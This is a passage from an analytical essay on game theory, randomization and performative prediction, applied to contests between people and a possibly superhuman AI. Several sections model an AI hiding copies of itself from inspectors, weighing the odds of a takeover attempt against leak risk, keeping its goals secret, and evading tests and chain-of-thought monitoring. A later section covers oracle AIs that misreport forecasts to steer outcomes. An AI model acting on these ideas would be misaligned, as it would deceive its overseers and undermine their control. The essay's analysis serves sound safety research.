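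Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found how large a machine must be to predict essentially every move of a smaller one. In matching pennies, it needs about 2ᵏ states against a machine with k states, and the change is gradual, since a machine with 1.999ᵏ states already does almost as well. For k = 100 that is about 10³⁰ states, which gives the smaller machine little protection because a memory of b bits has 2ᵇ possible states. The larger machine therefore needs only a little over 100 bits of memory, and a cheap phone has billions. The smaller machine is vulnerable because it repeats its list of moves. Neyman and Okada point out that a machine with k states can carry out so few different strategies that choosing among them at random supplies only on the order of k log k bits of randomness for the whole game, which is almost nothing per round if the game is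 long enough.

Anyone who can keep tossing coins avoids this problem. People are poor at making up random sequences, as Hubáček and colleagues note, but they can use dice or a hardware random number generator. Against an AI system that could break into computers, the greater danger would be that the system reads the generator's output or tampers with it. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) models the first possibility as a repeated game in which one player's random source may leak to her opponent, and analyzes what payoff she can still guarantee herself.

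The same paper considers a team playing against a single adversary, which raises a further difficulty because von Neumann's theorem is about two players. For example, two guards might be able to stop an intruder only if they are both at whichever of two doors he chooses. If each guard tosses a separate coin, they are both at the right door a quarter of the time, and no other way of randomizing separately guarantees more. If they share one secret coin toss, they stop him half the time. People resisting a single AI system would often be in the guards' position and would need a way to share random choices without the system overhearing.

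### Knowing what game it is

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that Moriarty was intelligent enough to "visualize these possibilities" (the two stations). Holmes must also be able to visualize Moriarty's possibilities. Suppose Moriarty can telegraph an accomplice to wait at Canterbury while he goes to Dover himself. His payoff is then 100 whatever Holmes does, so Holmes gains nothing by randomizing. A highly capable AI system seems more likely to beat people by using an option they haven't foreseen than by predicting which of several known options they will pick. People may also have options that the system has overlooked.

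Getting the payoffs wrong can be nearly as bad. *Unknown Games*, Koolen's blog post about players who don't know which game they are in, uses two games with the same actions. One player chooses Top or Bottom and wants a high payoff, and the other chooses Left or Right and wants a low one.

| | First game: Left | First game: Right | Second game: Left | Second game: Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
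| Top | 8 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Bottom | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

In the first game the row player should choose Top 20% of the time, which guarantees him 4.8. In the second he should choose it 60% of the time, which guarantees 6.8. If he is in the second game but thinks he is in the first, an opponent who knows better can play Left and hold him to 3.6. Choosing Top every time would have guaranteed him 6, so a mix based on the wrong payoffs can be worse than complete predictability. The opponent here benefits from knowing which game it is, although using such knowledge repeatedly can reveal it.

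### When both sides can lose

In a zero-sum game every equilibrium has the same value, so it doesn't matter which one the players expect. Other games can have several equilibria with very different results. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or if both keep right, and both of these outcomes are equilibria. It is also an equilibrium for each driver to toss a coin, but then they collide half the time. These drivers therefore want to be predictable. A driver who treats the other as an enemy can still toss a coin, which guarantees her a 50% chance of avoiding a collision whatever the other does, but she would be safer if both predictably kept to the same side.

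Prediction can even hurt the predictor. Suppose that two sides in a dispute must each decide whether to back down. If neither backs down, both lose 10. If only one backs down, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. If both back down, each gets 1. A side that commits to standing firm wants its opponent to predict this, because the opponent will then back down and accept 0 rather than lose 10. A struggle over control of an AI system might be somewhat like this. The minimax theorem doesn't determine who would prevail in such a standoff.

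Randomness matters even less when games of this kind are repeated. Hubáček and colleagues show that if each player has some equilibrium that gives them a higher payoff than the minimum the others can force on them, the repeated game has equilibria that need only a fixed number of random bits, however many rounds there are. The players can follow a predictable schedule for most of the game, because anyone who exploited it would lose more from later retaliation than they gained. In one of their examples, one player can stop randomizing altogether without helping the other, whose payoff is then 0 whatever she does.

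### When the value favors one side

Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem limits only what a player can gain by prediction, and a player with better options may not need to predict anything. Siegfried describes a 1913 paper in which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo analyzed positions in chess, a zero-sum game, that White is sure to win with correct play. Black gains nothing by choosing moves at random in these positions, because White can win whatever Black does.

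The inspectors' chances likewise depend on how many places they can search. If the AI hides its copy in one of 100 data centers chosen at random, and they have time to search only one, they will find it 1% of the time. Randomizing their search guarantees them that 1%, but no more. Knowing exactly where they would look would raise the AI's chance of success only from 99% to 100%, so it has little need to predict their search. The inspectors' best hope is to keep searching. If they chose at random from all 100 centers each time, they would have about an even chance of finding the copy within 69 searches.

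Foresight helps the side with the worse odds much more. If the inspectors could search 99 of the 100 centers and skipped one at random, the copy would survive 1% of the time, but if the AI learned in advance which center they would skip, the copy would survive every time.

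## The case that a published forecast can still come true

Most people who react to a forecast are not trying to prove it wrong, so a forecaster who knows how they will react can allow for it in advance. Suppose that a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but that some of her supporters stay at home when she looks likely to win easily. Her share of the vote is then

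R(ŷ) = 0.70 − 0.2ŷ,

where ŷ is the published forecast. If the forecaster publishes 60%, she gets 58%. Publishing 58% instead brings some supporters back, and she gets 58.4%. The forecast that comes true has to satisfy ŷ = 0.70 − 0.2ŷ, which gives ŷ = 0.70/1.2, or about 58.3%.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that a correct public forecast exists whenever the response function is continuous and bounded. They worked with the price of a commodity. That same year, Simon proved a similar result for elections, where voters may shift toward the leader (a bandwagon effect) or toward the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect).

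### The fixed-point theorem

A response function is continuous if the outcome never jumps when the published forecast changes slightly. It is bounded if the outcome always stays within a fixed range, as a vote share stays between 0 and 1.

Suppose the forecast ŷ and the outcome R(ŷ) are both single numbers between 0 and 1. Let h(ŷ) = R(ŷ) − ŷ, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. Since the outcome can't be below 0 or above 1, h(0) ≥ 0 and h(1) ≤ 0. If h is continuous, then by the intermediate value theorem h(ŷ) = 0 for some ŷ between 0 and 1. For that ŷ, R(ŷ) = ŷ, so the forecast comes true.

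Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the same argument with a drawing. They plot R inside a square, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. Any unbroken curve from the left side of the square to the right side must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. For several quantities at once, such as the prices of ten crops, the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the idea to any number of dimensions.

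The result can fail if either condition is missing. If a seller always charges a dollar more than the published forecast, and there is no limit to the price, no forecast of that price can be right. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field of that name, gives an example with a jump. An event is certain to happen if the forecaster gives it a probability below one half, and certain not to happen otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least one half. Votes come in whole numbers, so a real R also jumps, but small jumps do little harm. If no jump exceeds a hundredth of a percentage point, some forecast is right to within that amount.

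Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social forecasting was making a correct private prediction. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that a public forecaster needs to know much more than a private one. She has to know the response function R, which depends on how many people will believe her. In the election example, suppose only half the voters who might react believe the forecast. The response function becomes 0.65 − 0.1ŷ, and the fixed point moves to 59.1%. A forecaster who thinks everyone believes her publishes 58.3%, and the candidate gets 59.2%. This error is smaller than ordinary polling error, but misjudging how many people believe the forecast produces a larger error where people react more strongly.

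Palacio-Vera also studies a model in which people correct their expectations after each mistake. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, while "trackers" do the same, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a forecaster who can make a correct private forecast can also make a correct public one, even without knowing how widely people believe her. If everyone is a tracker, a public forecast that everyone believes can come true even when no correct private forecast is possible, so her main problem is getting people to believe her.

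A more basic objection is that uncertainty can remove the fixed point. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a market economy with uncertain conditions, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. So the 1954 theorem does not cover every kind of forecast an economist might want to publish.

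### How voters react to election forecasts

*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports two experiments on forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning. In the first, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race. Some saw the leading candidate's projected share of the vote and others saw her chance of winning. With typical polling data, a projected share of 55% corresponds to a chance of about 87%. On average, people who saw the 55% share expected her to get 56.5% of the vote, while people who saw the 87% chance expected 64.6%. The same polls can therefore produce different reactions depending on how the forecaster presents them, so a forecaster who has learned R for one format doesn't know it for another.

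The second experiment was a voting game with 1,171 players and real money. Each player joined one of two teams at random and started with $15. In each of five rounds, players could pay $1 to cast a vote that they were told would raise their team's chance of winning. Players then gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a projected vote share and a probability of winning. They believed these figures came from a poll of the players, but the researchers had drawn them at random, so any difference in voting was a reaction to the forecast. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the probability was 20 points away from 50%, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points away. Varying the projected vote share between 40% and 60% had no detectable effect.

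Lower turnout doesn't necessarily change who wins. If the same proportion of each side stays at home, the vote shares stay the same, so publishing a forecast of those shares doesn't change them. There was no evidence in the game that players on the leading team reacted differently from players on the trailing one. But Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016, because the websites that published them had mostly left-leaning audiences. Forecasters gave her a 70% to 99% chance of winning, and she lost Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point each. If 7% of one candidate's supporters stayed at home in a state that would otherwise have split evenly, the other candidate would win it by about 3.6 points. However, a dollar in an online game is a poor substitute for the effort of going to the polls, and nobody has shown that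 Clinton's supporters reacted that strongly.

Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite research on French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. They also cite experiments in which researchers sent voters postcards about how close a race was and found no effect on turnout, although some recipients may never have read the postcards. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) partly addresses this problem. During the 2010 elections for US governors, the researchers asked voters how close they thought the race was before and after showing them different polls, to check whether the polls changed those beliefs.

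Forecasters' mistakes can also provide evidence that people react to forecasts. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, an error in FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House. Their odds on a betting market rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Little else was happening that could explain these moves, so traders were probably reacting to the forecast.

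### Finding the fixed point by trial and error

A forecaster who doesn't know R can publish a forecast, observe the result and try again. If the election with the response 0.70 − 0.2ŷ were repeated with the same voters, she could publish each result as her next forecast. Starting from 60%, her next forecasts would be 58%, 58.4%, 58.32% and so on, each a fifth as far from the fixed point as the one before.

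This fails if voters react too strongly. Suppose instead that the fixed point is 55%, and that near it each extra point in the forecast lowers the candidate's share by 1.5 points. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 47.5% and loses. If the forecaster publishes 47.5% next time, she gets 66.25%, and if the forecaster then publishes 66.25%, she gets about 38%. The forecaster names the wrong winner every time and the errors keep growing, even though a forecast of 55% would be correct.

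Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues extended this analysis to machine-learning models that make predictions about many people. They replaced R with a distribution map, written D. If θ stands for the settings of a model, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using that model. For a bank, the data would include applicants' incomes and credit histories as well as whether they repay. Companies commonly respond to changing data by retraining, which means choosing new settings that fit the data produced under the old ones:

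θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₜ)),

where Risk(θ, D) is the model's average loss, a measure of its error, on data from D.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if people's reactions are weak enough compared with how sharply the loss penalizes a badly chosen model. Let ε be the map's sensitivity, meaning that a change in θ moves the distribution of data by at most ε times as much. Let γ be the minimum rate at which the loss curves upward as θ changes, and let β be the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss can change when either θ or the data change. If ε < γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the end point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than one. When the forecast is a single number and the loss is squared error, γ and β both equal 2, so R must have a slope between −1 and 1. Of the two elections above, the one with a slope of −0.2 meets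 this condition and the one with a slope of −1.5 does not. If ε is γ/β or more, they showed that retraining may never settle.

### Stability, optimality and steering

When retraining does converge, it ends at a performatively stable model θ*, which has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own use produces. In other words, θ* minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ*)) over θ, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)), the loss when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

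Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version of their example, when the forecaster publishes a probability q of heads, the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2q. If she publishes 75%, the coin lands heads 75% of the time, so the forecast is stable and honest. But her average squared error is lowest when she publishes 83.3%, even though the coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time.

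The reason is that squared error has two parts. If she publishes p and the true probability is g, her average squared error is

(g − p)² + g(1 − g).

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. Publishing a higher number makes heads more likely and the coin more predictable. If she publishes 83.3%, the gain in predictability outweighs the error added by exaggerating, and her total error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

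Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce forecasting error, which they call learning and steering. A forecaster learns by fitting her model to how people behave now. She steers by publishing forecasts that move people toward behavior that is easier to predict. How far she can steer them depends on her power over them.

An AI forecaster could have the same incentive to exaggerate. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an online post by Johannes Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and others, considers an "oracle" AI that gives probabilities of possible outcomes. The oracle is trained with a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, under which a forecaster does best by reporting its true estimate if the forecast cannot affect the event. If the forecast can affect the event, the oracle may score better by reporting a probability that differs from its own estimate.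 A companion post by Treutlein and Hudson, *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, proposes to fix this by training the oracle so that it gets no credit for its influence on the event.

The distance between stable and optimal models is small when people react weakly, because Perdomo and colleagues' upper limit on it is proportional to ε. It can be very large when people react more strongly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the worst model available. This happens when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, so even the condition that guarantees convergence doesn't guarantee a good result.

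The forecaster might not notice that a stable model is not optimal. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that she can confirm that a model is stable by using it, collecting the data and checking that no other model would fit them better. To confirm that it is optimal, she would have to know what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data that a stable model generates never contradict it.

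### Accurate forecasts when the response jumps

All the positive results so far rely on continuity, which fails whenever people act on a cut-off. For example, school counselors may give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed level, so a tiny change in the forecast can make a large difference to a student. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who is allowed to randomize can achieve calibration without continuity. Calibration means that events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time.

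In Perdomo's setting, the forecaster knows some facts x about each case and publishes a forecast p. The outcome y may depend on x and p in any way at all, as long as it stays within a fixed range. Her forecasts must pass a collection C of tests. Each test c gives every case a weight between −1 and 1, based on x and p, and she passes if

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε,

where E is the average over cases and ε is now the error she is willing to accept. A test that gives every case a weight of 1 checks only that forecasts and outcomes agree on average, which is all that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon asked for. Other tests can check the forecasts for smokers, say, or for students at one school.

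The method has two stages. In the first, the forecaster makes n forecasts. Before each one, she looks at how earlier forecasts turned out, giving the most weight to those that resemble the case and the forecast she is considering. She publishes 100% if even forecasts close to 100% have been too low, and zero if even forecasts close to zero have been too high. Otherwise, there is a forecast in between at which past errors cancel out, and she can find it by repeatedly halving the range. Whatever happens next, an error there cannot add to an existing bias.

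By the end of this stage she has used n forecasting rules, one for each round. In the second stage, she picks one of these rules at random for every new case and publishes what it gives. For a finite collection of tests that vary continuously with the forecast, Perdomo proved that her error on every test is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

√(|C|/n) + 4√((ln|C| + ln(1/δ))/n),

where |C| is the number of tests. The computing time grows only with the square of n, so the method is practical as well as possible in principle.

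It can still need a lot of data. With 100 tests and 99% confidence, 10,000 cases guarantee an error of at most about 0.22, which is too loose to be useful. A million cases lower that bound to about 0.022. These are worst-case figures, so the actual errors may be smaller.

In an example from Perdomo, the probability of an event depends on the published forecast p. It is p + 0.01 if p is one half or less, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. No single forecast can be right, because the true probability is always one percentage point away from it. A forecast of 50% makes the probability 51%, and a forecast of 50.2% makes it 49.2%.

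Suppose she tosses a coin to choose between these two forecasts. Her average forecast is 50.1%, and the event happens (51% + 49.2%)/2 = 50.1% of the time, so the errors cancel out. She can pass any continuous test as precisely as she likes by moving the second forecast closer to 50%, since such a test gives almost the same weight to two nearly equal forecasts. Someone who grouped the cases by the exact number published would still find each forecast off by a full percentage point.

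The forecasts are also almost useless. If the outcome is scored as 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, a forecast near 50% is off by about one half either way, so the average squared error is about 0.25. If she always published zero, the event would happen only 1% of the time and her average squared error would be 0.01. That forecast is no further from the true probability than 50% was, but it makes the event very unlikely and therefore easy to predict. Always publishing 100% would give the same error, because the event would then happen 99% of the time. A forecaster who cared only about squared error would have no reason to prefer either forecast, even if the event were a bank failure.

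A forecaster cannot always steer the outcome. In Perdomo and colleagues' earlier example, the event happens exactly when its published probability is below one half. A forecaster who retrains on the last result alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 and is wrong every time. If she instead chooses at random, with equal odds, between forecasts just below and just above one half, the event happens half the time and she is calibrated, again with a squared error of about 0.25. No forecast can do better in this example. She is in much the same position as a player in matching pennies who tosses a fair coin.

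### Repeated forecasts and single events

These results show that a public forecast can come true even though people react to it, so Morgenstern was wrong to treat the reaction itself as a barrier. But the forecaster must still learn how people react, and a calibrated forecast may contain very little information.

Perdomo's guarantee for new cases assumes that the same forecast, in the same circumstances, always has the same effect. The basic theory of performative prediction makes a similar assumption, which Kehrenberg and colleagues describe as people reacting to each model as if it were the first. This wasn't true of drivers in Los Angeles, who reacted much less to the second freeway closure than to the first. The first stage of Perdomo's method doesn't need such an assumption. Its errors cancel out in the long run even against an opponent who sees each forecasting rule before choosing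 the outcome, but that doesn't guarantee that the next forecast will be right.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines what a forecaster can learn by testing a model on a small group before releasing it to everyone. For example, a company might try out a new route-planning app in San Francisco before offering it to the whole Bay Area. The theory, which allows for reactions that depend on what has happened before, shows that such a test can also mislead the company. In the worst case, the test group reacts in ways that confirm the forecasts but the wider population reacts in ways that refute them, so the company is most confident in its app just before the app fails.

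Rodemann and colleagues applied their theory to German employment records from 1975 to 2017. Job centers can use forecasts of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, which may help people find work and make the forecasts wrong. The more people the centers send on training because of the forecasts, the weaker the guarantee about the model's accuracy, so there is a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. They also found that retraining the model on data that the forecasts have distorted can improve the guarantee. The limits they derived hold for reactions that change continuously and describe the worst case, so a real trial may be much more informative.

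When an event happens only once, the forecaster gets one attempt and may have no chance to test a forecast beforehand. The 1954 theorem still applies, so if the response is continuous and bounded, some public forecast would come true, but the proof doesn't identify which one. Perdomo's formula doesn't help either, because with n = 1 the error it allows is larger than the largest possible error. An AI system planning to take control from people would be in this position if its plan depended on how they would respond to something they had never seen before. It would have to infer their response from theory or from similar events, and people may behave differently in new circumstances.

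## The case that a secret forecast escapes the problem

A planner with only one attempt can avoid the difficulties of public forecasting by telling nobody what it expects. In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, as Palacio-Vera describes it, the correct private forecast is the solution to the equations that describe the market. People cannot react to a forecast they have never heard of, so the forecaster only has to understand how they already behave. She doesn't need a fixed point, or to know how many people would believe her.

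An AI system could go further by hiding the fact that it was making forecasts, so that people kept to the routines it had learned from. It could also publish a false forecast while privately holding a correct one. Palacio-Vera points out that forecasters could do this if they knew exactly how far people believed them. In the election where a published forecast ŷ gives the candidate a share of 0.70 − 0.2ŷ, a forecaster who publishes 50% can privately expect 60%.

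The argument covers only forecasts that stay unexpressed, and an action can express a forecast. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) gives the example of a school that places a new pupil in a reading group for poor performers, which reveals the school's expectations to anyone who knows the group's purpose. Even if the AI reveals nothing about its forecast, people may still be able to work it out for themselves.

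### Working out a forecast that nobody announced

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines a person whose main aim is to prove a predictor wrong, as a poker player's or a general's might be. The value she puts on surprising him is greater than the difference between her best and worst options, so she will take any option that he doesn't expect. She also knows everything the predictor knows about her, including the general rules he reasons from, and she has time to work out what follows before she must choose. The argument then runs as follows:

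1. Suppose that the predictor's information implies that she will take a particular option, and that she really will take it.
2. She has the same information, so she works out the same forecast.
3. She wants to surprise him, so she takes a different option.
4. This contradicts the first step, so his information implies either a false forecast or no forecast.

If all the predictor's information is true, it cannot imply anything false, so it implies no forecast. Scriven accepted that psychologists can often protect a forecast by keeping it from the people concerned, but he thought this one could not be made even in secret: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

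Hiding the forecast from such a person achieves nothing unless the predictor also hides some of his data or his method. Scriven allowed that a predictor with a skill nobody understands is as well placed as one with secret data, as long as the skill remains a mystery. A superhuman AI might be in that position, since people could have every record it held on them and still not see what it had inferred from those records.

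Trying to duplicate a forecast also carries a risk. A person who overestimates the predictor's insight, and does the opposite of what a brilliant predictor would expect, may do what a mediocre one expected. Choosing at random avoids this mistake, but with n equally likely options the predictor will still guess right 1/n of the time. Scriven therefore reckons that duplicating the forecast is worth u/n more to the person than choosing at random, where u is the value of surprise. This difference is half of u with two options and a tenth of u with ten.

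She can also lower the predictor's odds by adding options, without modeling him. In Scriven's Cold War example, the Soviet Union can attack New York or Los Angeles, and the United States has a 75% chance of stopping the attack if it puts all its interceptors around the right city. If it has to guess the city, its overall chance is 37.5%. If the Soviet Union adds three cities to its list, that chance falls to 15%.

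### Who finishes the calculation

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, agreed that the predictor can't succeed by allowing for the other person's contrariness and reversing his forecast, because she can duplicate whichever forecast he ends with, however often he changes his mind. But they found that Scriven had tacitly assumed that both people could have enough computing power at once. The predictor needs enough to finish his forecast, and the person he is predicting, whom they called the avoider, needs enough to duplicate it.

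The predictor and the avoider may not both be able to foresee what the other will do. Suppose each can find this out only by simulating the other's whole calculation, and that a simulation takes at least one step more than the calculation it copies. If the predictor runs for P steps and the avoider for A steps, the predictor can finish only if P ≥ A + 1, and the avoider only if A ≥ P + 1. The two conditions cannot both hold.

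If only the predictor finishes calculating, the avoider never learns his forecast, and it comes true. If he doesn't finish, he has to guess, and she escapes if she has enough computing power to duplicate his guess. If neither finishes, both have to guess. Lewis and Richardson conceded that for any given predictor there could be an avoider with enough computing power to escape him, but held that for any given avoider there could also be a predictor powerful enough to forecast her. They denied that any one avoider could escape every possible predictor.

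They considered an avoider with no limit on her calculations, who puts off her choice until she has finished them. But then the predictor could be unlimited too, and the two would calculate forever, like Morgenstern's Holmes and Moriarty.

A forecaster can sometimes predict the result of a calculation without simulating each step. Someone who knows the formula for the sum of the first million whole numbers can beat a machine that adds them one at a time. Because of such shortcuts, the side with more computing power doesn't always win. But shortcuts can't let both sides reliably finish their calculations, because Scriven's contradiction would then return.

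So whether a secret forecast succeeds depends on who can model whom, which generally favors the side with more computation. People facing a superhuman AI have one large advantage, even if the AI has more computation. Its developers can copy and run its files, but nobody can yet copy a human brain into a computer.

In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, Ismail (2022) assumes that a rational human can read and copy an AI's strategy, but that the AI cannot clone the human's brain. He defines a superhuman AI as one that never does worse than this human in any two-player game in which both players see every move, and never plays below average by the standards of human experts. He proves that no such AI can exist under his assumptions.

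The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The total payoff grows each time someone continues, but whoever stops takes the larger share. Whoever moves last should stop, so the player before should stop first, and the same reasoning leads back to stopping on the first move. In experiments with long centipede games, most people continue for a while and earn much more than they would by stopping at once. An AI that almost always stopped at once would therefore do worse than average. If it tends to continue, a human who has read its strategy can choose the best moment to stop and finish ahead of it.

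Ismail's definition is strict, because an AI could lose at the centipede game and still win every contest that mattered for control. He also notes that the proof fails without access to the AI's strategy, since the human could then respond only to a belief about it, which might be wrong. Having a model's files doesn't provide that access, because they contain billions of numbers and nobody can read a strategy from them as one might from a short program.

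### Forecasting an opponent that is smarter

People can predict something useful about an AI without reproducing its reasoning. Its goals may be easier to foresee than its moves, as with the chess engine Stockfish. Defenders who think a hostile AI would want money, computing power and copies of itself can guard those things without knowing how it would go after them. Scriven noted that a forecast becomes safer as it becomes less specific. Even if nobody can tell which of 20 options an avoider will take, she probably won't take the last one on the list. But a forecast of goals doesn't include a date or a method, so defenders have to guard everything the AI might want, all the time. They may also be wrong about what it wants.

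Opponents may also detect an intention before anyone acts on it. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, describe two firms deciding whether to sue each other. Suing earns a firm a small reward r and costs the other firm a large penalty p. In ordinary game theory both firms sue, because suing adds r whatever the other firm does. Each then ends up with r − p, but would have had 0 if neither had sued.

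But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. Suppose a firm thinks a plan to sue would leak with probability ε, and that the other firm would sue if it found out but not otherwise. Suing is then worth r − εp on average and holding back is worth 0, so the firm holds back if εp > r. With r = 1 and p = 20, any leak risk above 5% is enough to deter it. Even an unsophisticated firm can deter a suit this way, as long as it might find out and its response would hurt. *Translucent Players* (2016) uses the same idea, with a probability α that the other player detects a change of strategy, to explain why people cooperate in social dilemmas.

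In Halpern and Pass's example, the firm collects its reward even if the plan leaks, but a leak might stop an AI's bid for control. Suppose that success is worth r to the AI, discovery is worth −p, doing nothing is worth 0, and ε is the AI's own estimate of the probability of a leak. An attempt is then worth (1 − ε)r − εp, and the AI holds back only if ε > r/(r + p). If r were 19 times p, it would hold back only if it put the risk of a leak above 95%. Because the decision depends on the AI's estimate, even defenders who were very likely to catch it would not deter it if it believed they were unlikely to.

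Translucency can also make a rational player harder to forecast. Halpern and Pass consider people who know only that every player is rational and would still believe the others rational after changing strategy. Such people can rule out a strategy only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative, and they can repeat this test on the strategies that remain. With r = 1 and p = 20, the worst result of suing is −19 and the best result of holding back is 0, so they can't rule out holding back, and they can't rule out suing either. Ordinary game theory would predict a lawsuit with certainty. To forecast a translucent AI, people would also need to know how it believed they would react.

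### When it pays to be predictable

The two firms could do better still if each could read the other's plan in full. In a program equilibrium, an idea Halpern and Pass credit to Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Suppose both firms submit the program "hold back if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise sue". Both hold back and get 0. A firm that submitted anything else would be sued and get −19 at best, so neither gains by changing its program. Each program only compares the two texts, so neither has to simulate the other, which avoids the race to finish first.

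Here each firm wants the other to predict it correctly. Tennenholtz, and later Ehud Kalai and colleagues, showed that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone. An AI willing to bargain could therefore gain by letting people verify its intentions. Matching pennies offers no such gain, because no outcome is better for both players than the value of the game.

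Halpern and Pass point out that program equilibrium requires every player to know every other player's program, an assumption they drop in their own model. People would need some other evidence of what today's AI models will do.

### What developers can see

The most direct evidence comes from running the model. Scriven suggested that someone who couldn't understand a predictor's skill might still duplicate his forecasts by finding a second predictor that matched the first. A copy of an AI model is such a match. Running the copy takes about as much computing power as running the original, and the people running it don't have to be as intelligent as the model.

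Developers already test models this way before release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the model's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding system. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

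Tests like these show what a model does in situations that resemble the tests, and a model that detected a test might behave differently. They can also miss rare behavior. If a model did something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks on average, a run of 54,000 independent tasks would miss it about 58% of the time. An attempt to take control might be rarer than that and might depend on circumstances that no tester had thought of.

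Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out, known as the chain of thought, which could reveal a goal or a forecast before the model acts on it. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI now reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and in OpenAI's overall evaluations Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. Even so, OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model that don't rely on its chain of thought.

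How much of a model's reasoning developers can read depends partly on how they build the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the design OpenAI had used for Astra alarmed several safety experts. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. For now, written reasoning gives developers a partial view of how a model reasons, and that view may be getting worse. Written reasoning that shows no sign of a hidden plan is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

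### Hiding a forecast, a goal or a random draw

An AI that kept its forecasts secret would gain little if its opponents suspected that they were being predicted. Suppose an AI is hiding a copy of itself in one of two data centers and expects inspectors to search the northern one, because they always have. Keeping that forecast secret helps only until the inspectors realize that their habit is obvious. If they then choose by tossing a coin, the AI can no longer make a useful forecast of where they will search.

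A secret goal would protect the AI much better than a secret forecast. Inspectors who don't suspect that the AI wants to copy itself won't search either center, and they have no reason to toss coins or wonder what it knows about them. But a goal usually lasts longer than a forecast, so if inspectors discover it once, in a test or in the AI's written reasoning, they can use it to interpret whatever the AI does next.

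The result of a random draw, like Holmes's choice of station, has to stay secret only until the other side has chosen. An AI that picked a data center this way could safely reveal its probabilities. Developers who ran a duplicate of the AI would learn the same probabilities, but the duplicate's draw could differ unless they also reproduced the source of randomness. Revealing the AI's goal would be riskier, because inspectors who knew it would have a strong reason to insist on searching both centers.

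## The case that a powerful actor can use self-fulfilling beliefs

Hiding a forecast helps against people who would avoid doing what it predicts. Depositors in a bank run instead do what is predicted, since each wants to withdraw if the others will. Someone who wants the bank to fail therefore has no reason to keep a forecast of its failure secret, and may do better to announce it as widely as possible.

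### Soros's theory of boom and bust

In *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle* (2014), Soros restated a theory of markets he had first published in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). It rests on two principles. Fallibility is the principle that people's overall view of a situation they take part in is always biased, inconsistent or both. Reflexivity is the principle that these flawed views change the situation through people's actions.

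Soros says thinking has a cognitive function, which is to understand the world, and a manipulative function, which is to change it to one's own advantage. The two can interfere with each other. "It is raining" is true or false whatever anyone believes, but "I love you" may affect the person who hears it, whose response may then change the speaker's feelings. In such cases, the facts are not an independent test of people's beliefs, because the beliefs helped to produce them.

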